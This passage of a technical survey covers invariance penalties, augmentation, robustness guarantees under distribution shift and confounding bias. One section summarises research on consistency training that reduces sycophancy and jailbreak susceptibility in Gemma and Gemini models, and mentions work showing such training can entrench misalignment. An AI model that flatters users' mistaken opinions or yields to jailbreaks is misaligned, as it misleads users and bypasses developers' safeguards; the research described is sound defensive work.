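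In a simulation, Wang and colleagues compared RICE with ERM on the original data and with two ways of training on augmented data without a penalty. One minimizes the average loss over the transformed versions, and the other minimizes the loss under the worst transformation. The target is the area of a triangle plus noise, and in the training data the noise is correlated with the triangle's orientation. The transformations, such as rotation, preserve the area. Plain ERM predicted best when the correlation in the test data resembled that in training and worst when it was reversed. RICE had the lowest worst-case error of the four methods, and its error stayed close to the variance of the noise throughout.

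In the first image experiment, each handwritten digit has two possible ink colours and two possible background colours in training, while test images have random colours. The only transformation replaces a coloured digit with its black-and-white original. RICE reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Wang and colleagues trained six other methods on the same coloured and black-and-white images, and the best reached 28.1%, while ERM reached 13.3% and IRM 15.8%.

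ERM's loss allows a network to classify coloured digits by colour and uncoloured ones by shape, which fits every training image but fails on the test. The penalty rules this out by requiring the same output for the coloured and uncoloured versions of a digit. The performance gap still overstates the case against augmentation, because the baselines were never trained on randomly recoloured digits, which would have broken the association between colour and label.

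PACS is a harder test, with seven kinds of object shown as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. To transform the images, Wang and colleagues used CycleGAN, a generative method that learns to translate images from one collection into the style of another without matched examples. They also trained a model by ERM on the same generated images to check whether the images alone explained the improvement.

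| Style held out for testing | ERM | ERM with the generated images | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Art | 84.7% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| Cartoons | 80.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Sketches | 79.3% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| Average | 85.5% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

Training ERM on the generated images raised its average by 0.2 points, while using them in a penalty raised it by 2.9. RICE also beat the control on every style. Wang and colleagues took the results for ERM without generated images from an earlier benchmark and give no margins of error, so the 0.2 points may be noise. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections, RICE averaged 79.3%, ERM 77.5% and the best competing method 78.6%.

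### What the weight costs

A larger λ gives more protection against a shift but a worse fit to the training distribution. In the table of CoRe's results, this protection raised error on data like the training data by one to eleven percentage points. The error can also rise suddenly as λ increases. In the invented collection of cows and camels, when λ reaches 0.42, the label of a cow-like animal on sand switches and accuracy on the original collection drops from 90% to 75%.

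Validation data from the training distribution cannot settle the choice, because a spurious feature still helps there and the best score tends to go to a weight that is too small. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest weight that does not yet increase the validation loss considerably, and they call the choice somewhat subjective. They also derive a rule for small shifts. Let ξ be the largest squared shift in style one expects, measured against the variation already present within groups. For a version of CoRe that penalises the standard deviation of the loss within each group, the worst-case loss is then approximately

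training loss + √ξ × (average standard deviation of the loss within groups),

so the right weight is √ξ. The rule tells a modeller how to convert an expected shift into a weight, but the modeller still has to guess the shift.

The augmentations may also be flawed. An infinite weight is reasonable only if they never change the right answer, and Yang and colleagues show that the weight must otherwise be finite. In one of their regressions, the augmentation perturbed 24 dimensions, including some that affected the target, and the best weight was 3.2. The best weight also depends on the scale of D. Botev and colleagues measured loss and penalty in the same units and found that λ = 1 worked well, while accuracy was lower at zero and at very large values. Wang and colleagues used 0.25 for the digits and 0.5 for PACS and VLCS.

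### Penalties on pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks or older image classifiers. Modellers today usually start from a large pretrained model, which may already have some of the invariance they want, but ordinary training does not necessarily preserve it. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a pretrained model fine-tuned on medical scans with ERM did not generalise to new domains, even though its features had been stable across domains before fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) avoid fine-tuning because it can distort what the model has learned. They freeze the pretrained network and add the missing invariance by attaching small *adapter* networks to its output.

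*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports a result that isolates the effect of a consistency penalty on SAM3, a pretrained model that outlines objects in images. The task was outlining cell nuclei, scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. Conventional fine-tuning scored 0.7845. A method with the penalty scored 0.7942, but the same method without it scored 0.7772, so the penalty accounts for the whole improvement. Requiring agreement between all pairs indiscriminately scored 0.7738, slightly worse than requiring none. The review concludes that the main danger is "enforcing consistency across the wrong variation". The differences are small, but they agree in direction with the PACS control and the Waterbirds comparison by Yadav and colleagues.

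For language models, training on augmented data can also enforce invariance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken opinion, in Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The augmentation adds such an opinion to a question. In *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the model answers the original question and is then trained to give the same answer to the augmented one. The loss, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes as −Σ log π(y | x) over the augmented prompts x, has the form of augmented ERM. But the label y is the model's own answer to the original question, so fitting it also enforces agreement between the answers to the two prompts.

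Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with an explicit penalty on the squared difference between the network's internal activations on the two prompts. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT made models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The penalty was also harder to tune. It needed a weight of 0.0001, and training diverged when the penalty covered every position in the prompt instead of only the closing words that both prompts share.

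BCT also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on altered questions paired with an older model's answers, except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest model. But the older model was weaker, so the quality of its answers may explain the difference. Training on the model's own answers is also risky, because its answer to the plain question may be bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines cases where this kind of training reinforces behaviour that developers would want to remove.

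## What does invariance guarantee when the distribution shifts?

A test set shows how a model copes with one particular shift. A guarantee has to hold for data that nobody has collected, so it needs an assumption about what those data share with the training data. Wang and colleagues, who introduced RICE, assume that the target always comes about in the same way:

Y = m(g(X), η), with η independent of g(X).

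Here X is the input, g(X) is its content, and the noise η is everything else that affects the target. The functions g and m and the distribution of η stay fixed, but the inputs can have any distribution. The noise must be independent of the content, but it can be correlated with the style, and that correlation can vary between populations.

A predictor's *worst-case loss* is its highest average loss over all the populations that fit this description. The lowest worst-case loss that any predictor can achieve is the *minimax risk*, and a predictor that achieves it is *minimax optimal*.

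### Transformations that preserve content

A *causal invariant transformation* is a map T such that g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input x. It formalises an edit that may change the style but not the content. A set of these transformations is a *causal essential set* if, for any two inputs with the same content, some finite sequence of transformations from the set turns one into the other. For example, if photographs with the same content differed only in their angle, measured in whole degrees, then rotation by one degree would form an essential set by itself, because repeating it reaches every other angle.

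Essential sets are rarely so small. In the triangle simulation, where the content is the triangle's area, Wang and colleagues give an essential set that includes a continuous range of rotations and stretches. But they ran the simulation with five fixed transformations, such as a rotation by 15°. Sequences of those five cannot reach every triangle with a given area, so strictly they are not an essential set.

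In another respect, the definition is stricter than the theory requires. Two inputs only need to be linked by a chain of transformations, each followed forwards or backwards. In the coloured-digit experiment, the only transformation removes the colour, so no sequence of transformations can turn a red 3 into a blue one. But both become the same black-and-white 3, so a model that gives each digit the same output as its uncoloured version must also give the red and blue 3s the same output.

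### Three theorems

For each value w of the content, let φ(w) be the prediction with the lowest average loss on training inputs with that content. By Theorem 1, the best predictor based on content alone, φ(g(x)), is minimax optimal.

The proof compares the content predictor φ(g(x)) with any rival predictor h. For any permitted population P, we can construct a second population Q with the same inputs, but with the noise drawn independently of the whole input before the targets are computed with m. Q is also permitted. Style carries no extra information about the target in Q, so h cannot do better there than the content predictor. The content predictor has the same loss in Q as in P, because content and target have the same joint distribution in both. The loss of h in Q is therefore at least as large as the content predictor's loss in P.

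Using this result directly would require a formula for g, which nobody has for photographs. Theorem 2 replaces the formula with the set of all causal invariant transformations. The content predictor also minimises

max_T E[ℓ(h(T(X)), Y)],

the highest average loss over all transformed versions of the training data. One of these transformations sends every input to a single standard representative of its content, as if each animal always appeared in the same pose against the same grey wall. After that change, the input reveals nothing except its content, and no rival can beat the content predictor. The content predictor's own loss is the same under every transformation.

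The maximum in Theorem 2 runs over far too many transformations to compute. Theorem 3 therefore needs only an essential set. It concerns the problem

minimise E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], subject to h(x) = h(T(x)) for every T in the set,

where the average is over the original training population. The solutions are exactly the content predictors. If two inputs have the same content, a sequence of transformations connects them, and h keeps the same value at each step. So h can depend on the input only through g(X), and among such functions φ has the lowest training loss. One training population is enough, and nobody has to write down g. RICE's penalty is a softer version of this constraint.

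### A linear example

Let X₁, η and N be independent standard normal variables, and let

X₂ = kη + N and Y = X₁ + η.

X₁ is the content. X₂ is the style, which is correlated with the target because the hidden variable η affects both. The number k sets the strength and direction of this correlation and equals 1 in training.

A predictor that gives X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of b has mean squared error (1 − bk)² + b². In training, X₂ is a noisy measurement of η, so least squares gives b = ½, with an error of 0.5. The invariant predictor sets b = 0, and its error is 1, the variance of η, for every k.

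Suppose the modeller augments the data by adding independent noise of variance v to X₂. Least squares on the augmented data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + v), which approaches but never reaches zero as v grows. A penalty with coefficient λ on the squared difference between the outputs for the original and noisy inputs would give a weight of 1/(2 + λv), so here the penalty has the same effect as noise with λ times the variance. The table shows each predictor's error on new inputs without added noise.

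| Training | Weight on X₂ | k = 1 | k = −1 | k = 10 | k = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 16.25 | 36.25 |
| Noise with v = 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 2.31 | 12.31 |
| Noise with v = 8 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| Exact invariance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.01 is luck, because X₂/10 is an almost perfect measurement of η at k = 10, which makes a weight of 0.1 nearly ideal. The same weight does badly at k = −10.

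If the shift can be arbitrarily large, only exact invariance keeps the worst-case error finite, as in CoRe's theorem. The invariant predictor is also minimax optimal without extreme shifts, as long as the association might vanish (k = 0). In that case the error is 1 + b², which exceeds 1 for every other predictor of this form. The proof of Theorem 1 also uses a population in which style and noise are independent.

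If the association can weaken but not vanish, exact invariance is too cautious. For example, if k stays between 0.5 and 1.5, a weight of 0.4 guarantees an error of at most 0.8, and the modeller could obtain that weight by adding noise with v = 0.5.

### What robustness costs

In the linear example, least squares has a lower error than the invariant predictor for every k between about 0.27 and 3.73. A modeller who chooses the invariant predictor accepts a higher error in this range in exchange for a lower error outside it.

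Many real shifts may lie inside such a range. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target. Models trained on all the features were in every case more accurate than models trained on only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. They also found that recent causal methods for generalising to new domains did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

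This result is consistent with Theorem 1, because a minimax optimal predictor can have higher error than another predictor in every population except the worst. Another of their findings fits the theory less well. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy between domains as the other models did, whereas the invariant predictor in the linear example has the same error everywhere. Perhaps the relation between causes and target changed between domains, or the datasets lacked some important causes.

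A trade-off also appears in experiments where the researchers control the shift. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, generated points in the shape of a windmill. Each point's label is the blade it lies on, and its distance from the centre gives a second attribute. The two agreed in 39,600 of the training points, and in the other 400 an intervention had set the distance at random. A network trained on all the points identified the blade 99.97% of the time when the two agreed, but only 58.56% of the time under the intervention. Giving the 400 points as much total weight as the rest raised accuracy under the intervention to 68.65%, but lowered it to 93.24% when the two agreed.

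Sreekumar and Boddeti attribute the lost accuracy to removing spurious information. But a point's position determines its blade exactly, so a perfect predictor would score 100% in both conditions. The network lost accuracy because the curved blades are harder to learn than the distance. In the linear example the loss is unavoidable, since X₁ contains no information about η.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. As fine-tuning covered more kinds of spurious correlation, versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL became more accurate on kinds it had not covered and less accurate on examples without such correlations.

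Part of the harm from invariance comes from enforcing too much of it. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* studies tissue slides whose stain colour varies between hospitals for irrelevant reasons, while some other differences between hospitals reflect the stage of patients' cancer. Randomising only the stain colour raised the score for detecting tumours at unseen hospitals to 90.5%, from 75.3% for the best earlier method. Augmentations that try to erase every difference between hospitals can distort the shapes of cells and so destroy useful evidence.

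### Guarantees from limited data

The theorems of Wang and colleagues treat the training distribution as known, which would take unlimited data. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, ask how many examples a learner needs. They consider classifiers with two labels and a known collection of transformations that preserve the label. Their learner picks the model whose highest training error over all the transformations is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its worst-case error is within ε of the best that any model in its class can achieve, provided that the number of examples is of the order of

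(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The complexity term d is a *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Here the class consists of every model combined with every transformation, and a larger d means that more data is needed. Linear transformations, such as rotating, shifting or masking an image, do not increase d if the model begins with a linear map, as most neural networks do. This is because a linear transformation followed by a linear map is another linear map, so the transformations add no new functions to the class. In other cases, transformations can make d arbitrarily large, even when the models alone have a VC dimension of 1.

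Montasser and colleagues also show that ordinary training on augmented data, meaning ERM on all the transformed copies, gives the guarantee if some model in the class makes no errors under any of the transformations. Otherwise, the model with the lowest average error may still have a high error on one transformation. For a finite collection of transformations, they instead run ERM repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations with the highest errors, and then choose one of the resulting models at random for each prediction.

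Worst-case error can be a poor criterion when every model does badly under one of the transformations. If one model has error rates of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations and another has 49% under all three, both have a worst case of 49%, so a minimax learner may return either. Montasser and colleagues therefore analyse two other goals: achieving low error under as many transformations as possible, and minimising the worst *regret*, which is the gap between a model's error under a transformation and the lowest error achievable under it.

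Sometimes a modeller has pairs of inputs that ought to share their content but no explicit transformations. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, study this case for linear classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained network. They assume that some part of the network's features has a fixed relation to the label, and they prove that

loss after the shift ≤ training loss + effect of changed content + sensitivity to changed style.

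Invariance eliminates only the last term. The training loss may rise when the classifier can no longer use style, and the loss on new photographs can still change if, for example, they contain more animals that are hard to tell apart.

Bai and colleagues' method computes the difference between the features of the two inputs in each pair, finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and removes those directions before training the classifier. CoRe's theorem assumed that paired images differ only in style, but this method allows noisy pairs. The extra loss from estimating the directions falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. It also depends on how large the noise is relative to the variation along the style direction that varies least among the pairs, so a thousand pairs with different backgrounds give little information about a feature that hardly changes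 between them.

In experiments with coloured digits and Waterbirds, deleting the directions improved average accuracy after the shift for all eight training objectives tested. It also beat a penalty on the same pairs in 15 of 16 comparisons. One reason is that the penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, including those where they differ only because of noise.

### Shifts that the guarantee does not cover

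The guarantee fails if the mechanism that produces the target changes. In the linear example, if the effect of X₁ doubled, so that Y = 2X₁ + η, the error of every predictor in the table would rise by 1.

The assumption can also fail when the frequency of each answer changes. In the invented example of cows and camels, three quarters of animals with a camel-like shape are camels if both animals are equally common. In the country where 90% of the animals are cows, three quarters of animals with that shape are cows. A classifier that relies on shape is still right 75% of the time there, but one that always answers "cow" is right 90% of the time. In this example, the kind of animal determines its shape, whereas in the model of Wang and colleagues, the content determines the target.

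Invariance also does not guarantee correct predictions for content that is absent from training. Wang and colleagues treat two predictors as the same if they differ only on content that has zero probability, and the training data determine φ only for content that occurs in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) similarly proves that the causal predictor is optimal only for causal factors within the range of the training data. If X₁ had always been between −1 and 1 in the linear example, many curves would fit the data as well as a straight line but give different predictions at X₁ = 5. Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for strings of bits also does not extend to longer strings, because their transformations preserve string length.

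Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a linear model in which inputs affect the target directly, but a hidden common cause can also make them correlated with it. If the inputs never shifted in some direction between training environments, the training data do not determine how much of the association in that direction is causal. When the test data do shift that way, the minimax risk grows in proportion to the mean squared size of the shift, whatever method the modeller uses. For large enough shifts, the best predictor gives those directions no weight.

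Methods designed for the shifts seen in training lose much of their advantage when the data shifts in new directions. If all of the shift is in new directions, the worst-case error of anchor regression, one such method, grows at the same rate as that of least squares. Kostin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted the activity of genes from the activity of three other genes. Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test data came from gene knockouts like those in training, but it fell further behind a predictor designed for unseen shifts as the share of new knockouts increased.

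Finally, the augmentations may miss part of the style. The linear example can be extended with a second style variable, X₃, which is η plus its own independent noise in training. Least squares then gives X₂ and X₃ a weight of ⅓ each. If the modeller fully randomises X₂ but overlooks X₃, the weight on X₃ rises to ½. If the association with η then reverses for X₃ alone, the error is 2.5, compared with 1.22 without augmentation. If it reverses for both variables, augmentation helps, reducing the error from 3 to 2.5.

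Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this for linear classifiers, in a simplified model where the features are independent given the label. Alavi groups the test inputs by which style features point to the wrong label. As edits randomise more of the features, accuracy on the worst group never falls, but accuracy on other groups can. A group loses accuracy when the edits randomise a helpful feature that had outweighed a misleading one and leave the misleading one in place.

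The edits do not always have to cover every style feature. If a feature agrees with the label with probability u in training, its strength in Alavi's model is log(u/(1 − u)). If the content is stronger than the unrandomised style features combined, the classifier correctly labels every group in which the content is not misleading. Suppose shape, the content, agrees with the label 75% of the time, landscape 80% and lighting 70%. Their strengths are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.85, so randomising the landscape is enough, but randomising only the lighting is not.

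Alavi also derives a bound that applies to any trained model. Leaving aside sampling error and faulty edits, the model's error on edited inputs is at most its error on the originals plus the rate at which the edits change its predictions. For example, a model that is wrong on 5% of photographs and changes its prediction for 2% of them when the background is edited is wrong on at most 7% of the edited photographs. The bound covers only the edits tested. Observed data cannot extend it to other shifts, because two causal models can produce identical training data and still differ on every group in which a style feature is misleading.

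More causal assumptions can narrow the set of possible target distributions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from several training domains and a diagram of which mechanisms may differ between them and the target domain. Among the target distributions consistent with the training domains and the diagram, its algorithm looks for the one on which the current classifier does worst, adds data from it to the training set, and repeats. In a test on coloured digits, with training domains like those of Arjovsky and colleagues, the first two rounds produced datasets with opposite associations between colour and label, so a classifier trained on both could no longer rely on colour.

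## Can augmentation undo the bias from an unobserved confounder?

The guarantees of Wang and colleagues assume that the noise in the target is independent of the content. A hidden cause that affects both breaks this assumption, and a model that ignores style perfectly can then still be wrong about the content. Suppose that C, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables, that nobody observes C, and that

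X₁ = C + N₁, X₂ = N₂, Y = X₁ + C.

Raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit. But least squares gives X₁ a weight of Cov(X₁, Y)/Var(X₁) = 1.5, because C tends to be high when X₁ is high. The extra 0.5 is *confounding bias*, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) ask how much of this bias augmentation can remove. They write the target as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal effect of the input X on the target Y, and ξ is a hidden error correlated with X. They aim to estimate f, which is also the best predictor of Y when X is set without regard to the hidden cause.

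### Augmentation as an intervention on the input

Let G be the random parameter of an augmentation, such as the angle of a rotation, and GX the altered input. The augmentation is *outcome-invariant* if f(GX) = f(X). In that case

Y = f(X) + ξ = f(GX) + ξ.

If an experimenter changed the process that produces the input so that GX occurred wherever X would have, the target would be f(GX) + ξ, which is the value of Y already in the dataset. The augmented data therefore have the same distribution as data from this intervention. Ilse and colleagues' condition, intervention-augmentation equivariance, concerns how style and content produce the input, whereas outcome invariance concerns only how the input affects the target.

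This is a soft intervention, so GX usually still depends on the hidden cause. To measure the bias that remains, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues use the *causal risk* R(h). This is the average loss of a predictor h when the input keeps its usual distribution but is drawn independently of the hidden error. The *causal excess risk* is the amount by which this exceeds the causal risk of f. With squared loss, it is

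CER(h) = R(h) − R(f) = E[(h(X) − f(X))²].

It is zero for f, and for least squares in the example above it is 0.5² × Var(X₁) = 0.5.

### When the bias falls

Their main theorem covers a linear model with Gaussian variables, where the augmentation adds Gaussian noise to the input in directions that don't change f's output. ERM on the augmented data then never has a higher causal excess risk than ERM on the original data. The formula for the bias shows why. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and c the vector of covariances between the inputs and the hidden error. Without augmentation, ERM's weights differ from the true ones by Σ⁻¹c. The added noise, with covariance Σ_G, is independent of the hidden error, so it doesn't change c, and the difference becomes (Σ + Σ_G)⁻¹c.

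The table shows the results of applying this formula to three cases. In all of them, Y = X₁ + C, so f(X) = X₁, and the modeller adds noise to X₂. The first row is the linear example from the discussion of distribution shift, with k = 1.

| How the inputs arise | CER without augmentation | CER with noise of variance 2 | CER as the variance grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = N₁, X₂ = C + N₂ | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
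| X₁ = C + N₁, X₂ = N₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ = C + N₁, X₂ = N₁ + N₂ | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Augmentation can remove all of the bias when the hidden cause affects only a feature that f ignores. It removes none in the second row, where the bias is entirely in the weight on X₁. Adding noise to X₁ would not be outcome-invariant, so no valid augmentation of this kind can correct that weight.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues state that the risk falls if and only if the noise perturbs features that are correlated with the hidden error. The third row is a counterexample, because noise on X₂ reduces the risk there even though X₂ is uncorrelated with C. Least squares uses X₂ because X₂ reveals part of N₁, which helps to infer C from X₁. The last step of their proof does not account for such correlations between features. The rest of the proof gives the exact condition, which is that augmentation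 achieves nothing only if ERM already gives zero weight to the augmented directions. This condition is more useful because a modeller can inspect the weights but cannot observe the hidden error.

Outcome invariance alone does not guarantee that an augmentation will help. The authors suggest that someone who doesn't know where the bias lies should use every outcome-invariant augmentation available and hope that some of them alter the features that carry it. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that conventional augmentations cannot remove confounding, since rotating or scaling a picture does not separate an object's colour from its shape. This is right when the hidden cause links colour to shape and the network's use of colour doesn't depend on the angle. It is not true in general, because the hidden cause may affect the same feature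 that an ordinary augmentation randomises.

### Treating the augmentation as an instrument

Economists have a standard remedy for confounding when they cannot run an experiment. An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is a source of variation in the input that is independent of the hidden error and affects the target only through the input. For example, a cigarette tax changes the price of cigarettes, and if it affects sales in no other way, the response of sales to the tax reveals the effect of the price. In a linear model with X = Z + C + N and Y = X + C, where Z is the instrument and all the variables on the right of the first equation are independent with variance 1, least squares gives X a weight of 4/3. The ratio Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X) gives the correct weight of 1. More generally, instrumental-variable regression looks for the function h that minimises

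R_IV(h) = E[(Y − E[h(X) | Z])²].

Instruments are hard to find for photographs or text, but the parameter of an augmentation resembles one. The modeller draws the angle of a rotation at random, so it is independent of the hidden error, and any effect it had on the target would have to come through the input. Unlike an instrument, though, the angle has no effect on the target, because f(GX) = f(X). With a cigarette tax, one learns from how sales respond. Because the target does not respond to the angle, the loss above is as low for a function that always predicts the average as it is for f.

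Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *IV-like* if it meets the other conditions but may carry no information about the target. Their *IV-like regression* combines the two losses,

R_IVL(h) = R_IV(h) + α R_ERM(h), with α > 0,

and they evaluate both on the augmented data with G in place of Z. The first term restricts the search to functions whose average output does not respond to G. The second selects one that predicts well.

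In the linear Gaussian model, G carries no information about Y, so the first term only penalises weight on the augmented directions, as added noise does. Minimising the combined loss therefore gives the same answer as ordinary augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α, which is 11 when α = 0.1. As in the earlier linear example, a squared invariance penalty with coefficient 1 + 1/α also gives this answer, so for this model the method offers a new justification for a familiar penalty.

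That justification is a worst-case guarantee. IV-like regression minimises the highest loss over all fixed shifts g that satisfy

Γᵀg gᵀΓ ≼ (1 + 1/α) Γᵀ Σ_G Γ.

Here Σ_G is the covariance of the parameter G, the matrix Γ maps the parameter to changes in the input, and A ≼ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. For noise in a single direction with standard deviation s, the set contains every shift of up to s√(1 + 1/α). This is about 3.3 standard deviations at α = 0.1, and a smaller α protects against larger shifts.

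The loss matches that of anchor regression, apart from a constant factor and a term that does not depend on h. *Anchor regression* (2018) introduced the method to interpolate between least squares and instrumental-variable regression, and proved a similar guarantee for shifts up to a chosen strength. An *anchor* is a recorded variable, such as the environment that a data point came from. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that the guarantee remains meaningful even if the anchor affects the target directly and so is not a valid instrument. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues add a way to create the anchor when the dataset records only X and Y.

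### A simulation that starts close to the answer

The first experiment uses 2,048 samples with 32-dimensional inputs. The researchers drew the coefficients of f and of the confounding at random, then added noise in all 31 directions perpendicular to f. ERM became less accurate as confounding increased. This augmentation brought the estimate closer to f, and IV-like regression brought it closer still. Instrumental-variable regression without the second term was unstable, as expected when many functions fit equally well.

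Constructing this augmentation requires knowing f, and the authors say they do so only for illustration. They add that the 31 directions are not enough to recover f. That is correct, but the directions determine everything about f except its length and sign, because only one line in 32 dimensions is perpendicular to all 31, and f must lie along it. A modeller who knew these directions could discard them and regress Y on the one remaining feature. If the hidden variables are independent with equal variances, the estimated length would typically be wrong by only about 3%, even at the strongest confounding tested. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about problems in which the modeller knows only a few directions that don't affect Y.

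In a more informative variant, the researchers kept each of the 31 directions with probability 2/3, which left about 11 dimensions in which f could point. The methods ranked in the same order, but every direction they kept was still exactly right.

### Light sensors and coloured digits

The optical-device data come from a physical experiment with a known hidden cause. A laptop screen shows pictures of 3 × 3 pixels, a webcam records them as X, and a light sensor produces a voltage Y. The hidden variable controls two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. There are 12 datasets of 1,000 samples each. The experimenters recorded the hidden variable, so the researchers could include it in a regression to estimate f and then withhold it from the methods under test.

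The score is the causal excess risk of the estimate divided by the sum of that risk and the risk of a constant prediction. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 0.5 for an estimate no better than assuming the picture has no effect on the voltage. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets. For IV-like regression, it shows the version that chooses α by estimating the length of f.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All augmentations |
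|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| ERM with augmentation | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| IV-like regression | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Instrumental-variable regression | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Every augmentation reduced ERM's error by more than the standard errors, which are mostly between 0.08 and 0.09. This is the paper's best evidence that ordinary augmentation can reduce real confounding bias. The absolute errors are still discouraging, because no method tested averaged below 0.5, the error a constant prediction would have had on every dataset.

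The results give little support to the claim that IV-like regression improves on plain augmentation. Its average is clearly lower only for Gaussian noise, and even that difference is smaller than the standard error of either average. Gaussian noise also fits the theory least well of the augmentations, because it changes the picture's total brightness, which the voltage depends on.

The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. RICE, which penalises the largest change in output, scored between 0.96 and 0.97, much worse than ERM. But the researchers fitted RICE by gradient descent, with 16 passes through the data, and used exact formulas for ERM and IV-like regression. They also gave RICE fewer original samples, to compensate for the extra copies it creates. The fitting procedure probably explains a gap this large, because an invariance penalty is very similar to IV-like regression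 in linear models.

The third test uses the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the association between colour and label reverses in the test data. The label influences the colour, so the target partly causes the input, a form of feedback the theory allows. The correct label f(x) is 1 for digits of five or more and 0 for the rest, but a quarter of the labels in the data are wrong. Setting the image to x therefore gives an average label of 0.5 f(x) + 0.25, so rounding the estimated causal effect recovers the correct classification.

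The augmentations were small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. ERM did poorly, augmentation improved it substantially, and IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation had the best result. Changing the hue slightly alters the colour, so the improvement is less surprising than the authors suggest when they remark that the augmentations do not directly manipulate colour.

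### Choosing α

In theory, with unlimited data, a smaller α is always at least as good. With 2,048 samples, intermediate values worked best. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues propose three ways to choose:

- Ordinary cross-validation picks the α that predicts best on held-out samples.
- Level-based cross-validation holds out some values of the augmentation parameter instead.
- Confounder correction estimates the length of f from the data, which requires a further assumption about the linear model, and picks the α whose solution has that length.

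They acknowledge that cross-validation stays within the training distribution, which is also a problem when choosing a penalty's weight. Holding out values of the augmentation parameter helps only partly. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization* recommends a similar procedure for anchor regression, which leaves out one environment at a time and picks the regularization strength with the best worst-case result. Real environments can differ in how the hidden cause acts, whereas held-out rotation angles all come from the same photographs, with the same confounding.

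### From one estimate to a range

The 2025 paper left approximate invariance to future work. *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, takes up the question. It also shows that outside the linear Gaussian setting with added noise, an outcome-invariant augmentation can increase the bias, which limits the original claim.

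The first row of the earlier table gives a simple case. Suppose the modeller halves X₂ in every training example, as one might fade the colours of every photograph. This augmentation is outcome-invariant because f ignores X₂. Least squares compensates by doubling the weight on X₂ from 0.5 to 1, so the causal excess risk on inputs with X₂ unhalved rises from 0.5 to 2.

The general formula has two terms. The first is a gain that grows as the augmentation destroys more information about the target. The second can have either sign, depending on whether the remaining bias is larger on average over the original inputs or the augmented ones. The second term vanishes if the modeller draws the transformation uniformly from a compact group, such as the four quarter-turns or all rotations. The reduction in causal excess risk then equals the increase in the lowest achievable prediction error. In the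 same example, randomly flipping the sign of X₂ raises that error from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the causal excess risk from 0.5 to 0.

Since even a helpful augmentation usually leaves some bias, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues no longer aim for a single estimate. *Partial identification* reports every function that is consistent with the data and with an assumed limit on the confounding. In one standard model, this set is

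E[(h(X) − h_ERM(X))²] ≤ σ²γ,

for centred variables, where σ² is the lowest achievable prediction error and γ is the assumed limit. In the second row of the table, σ² is 0.5 and the smallest limit that admits the truth is γ = 1. The weight on X₁ can then be anything from 1 to 2, and the weight on X₂ anything from −0.71 to 0.71. Adding noise of variance 8 to X₂ narrows its range to ±0.24, but the range for X₁ stays the same. Augmentation again provides information only about the directions that it perturbs.

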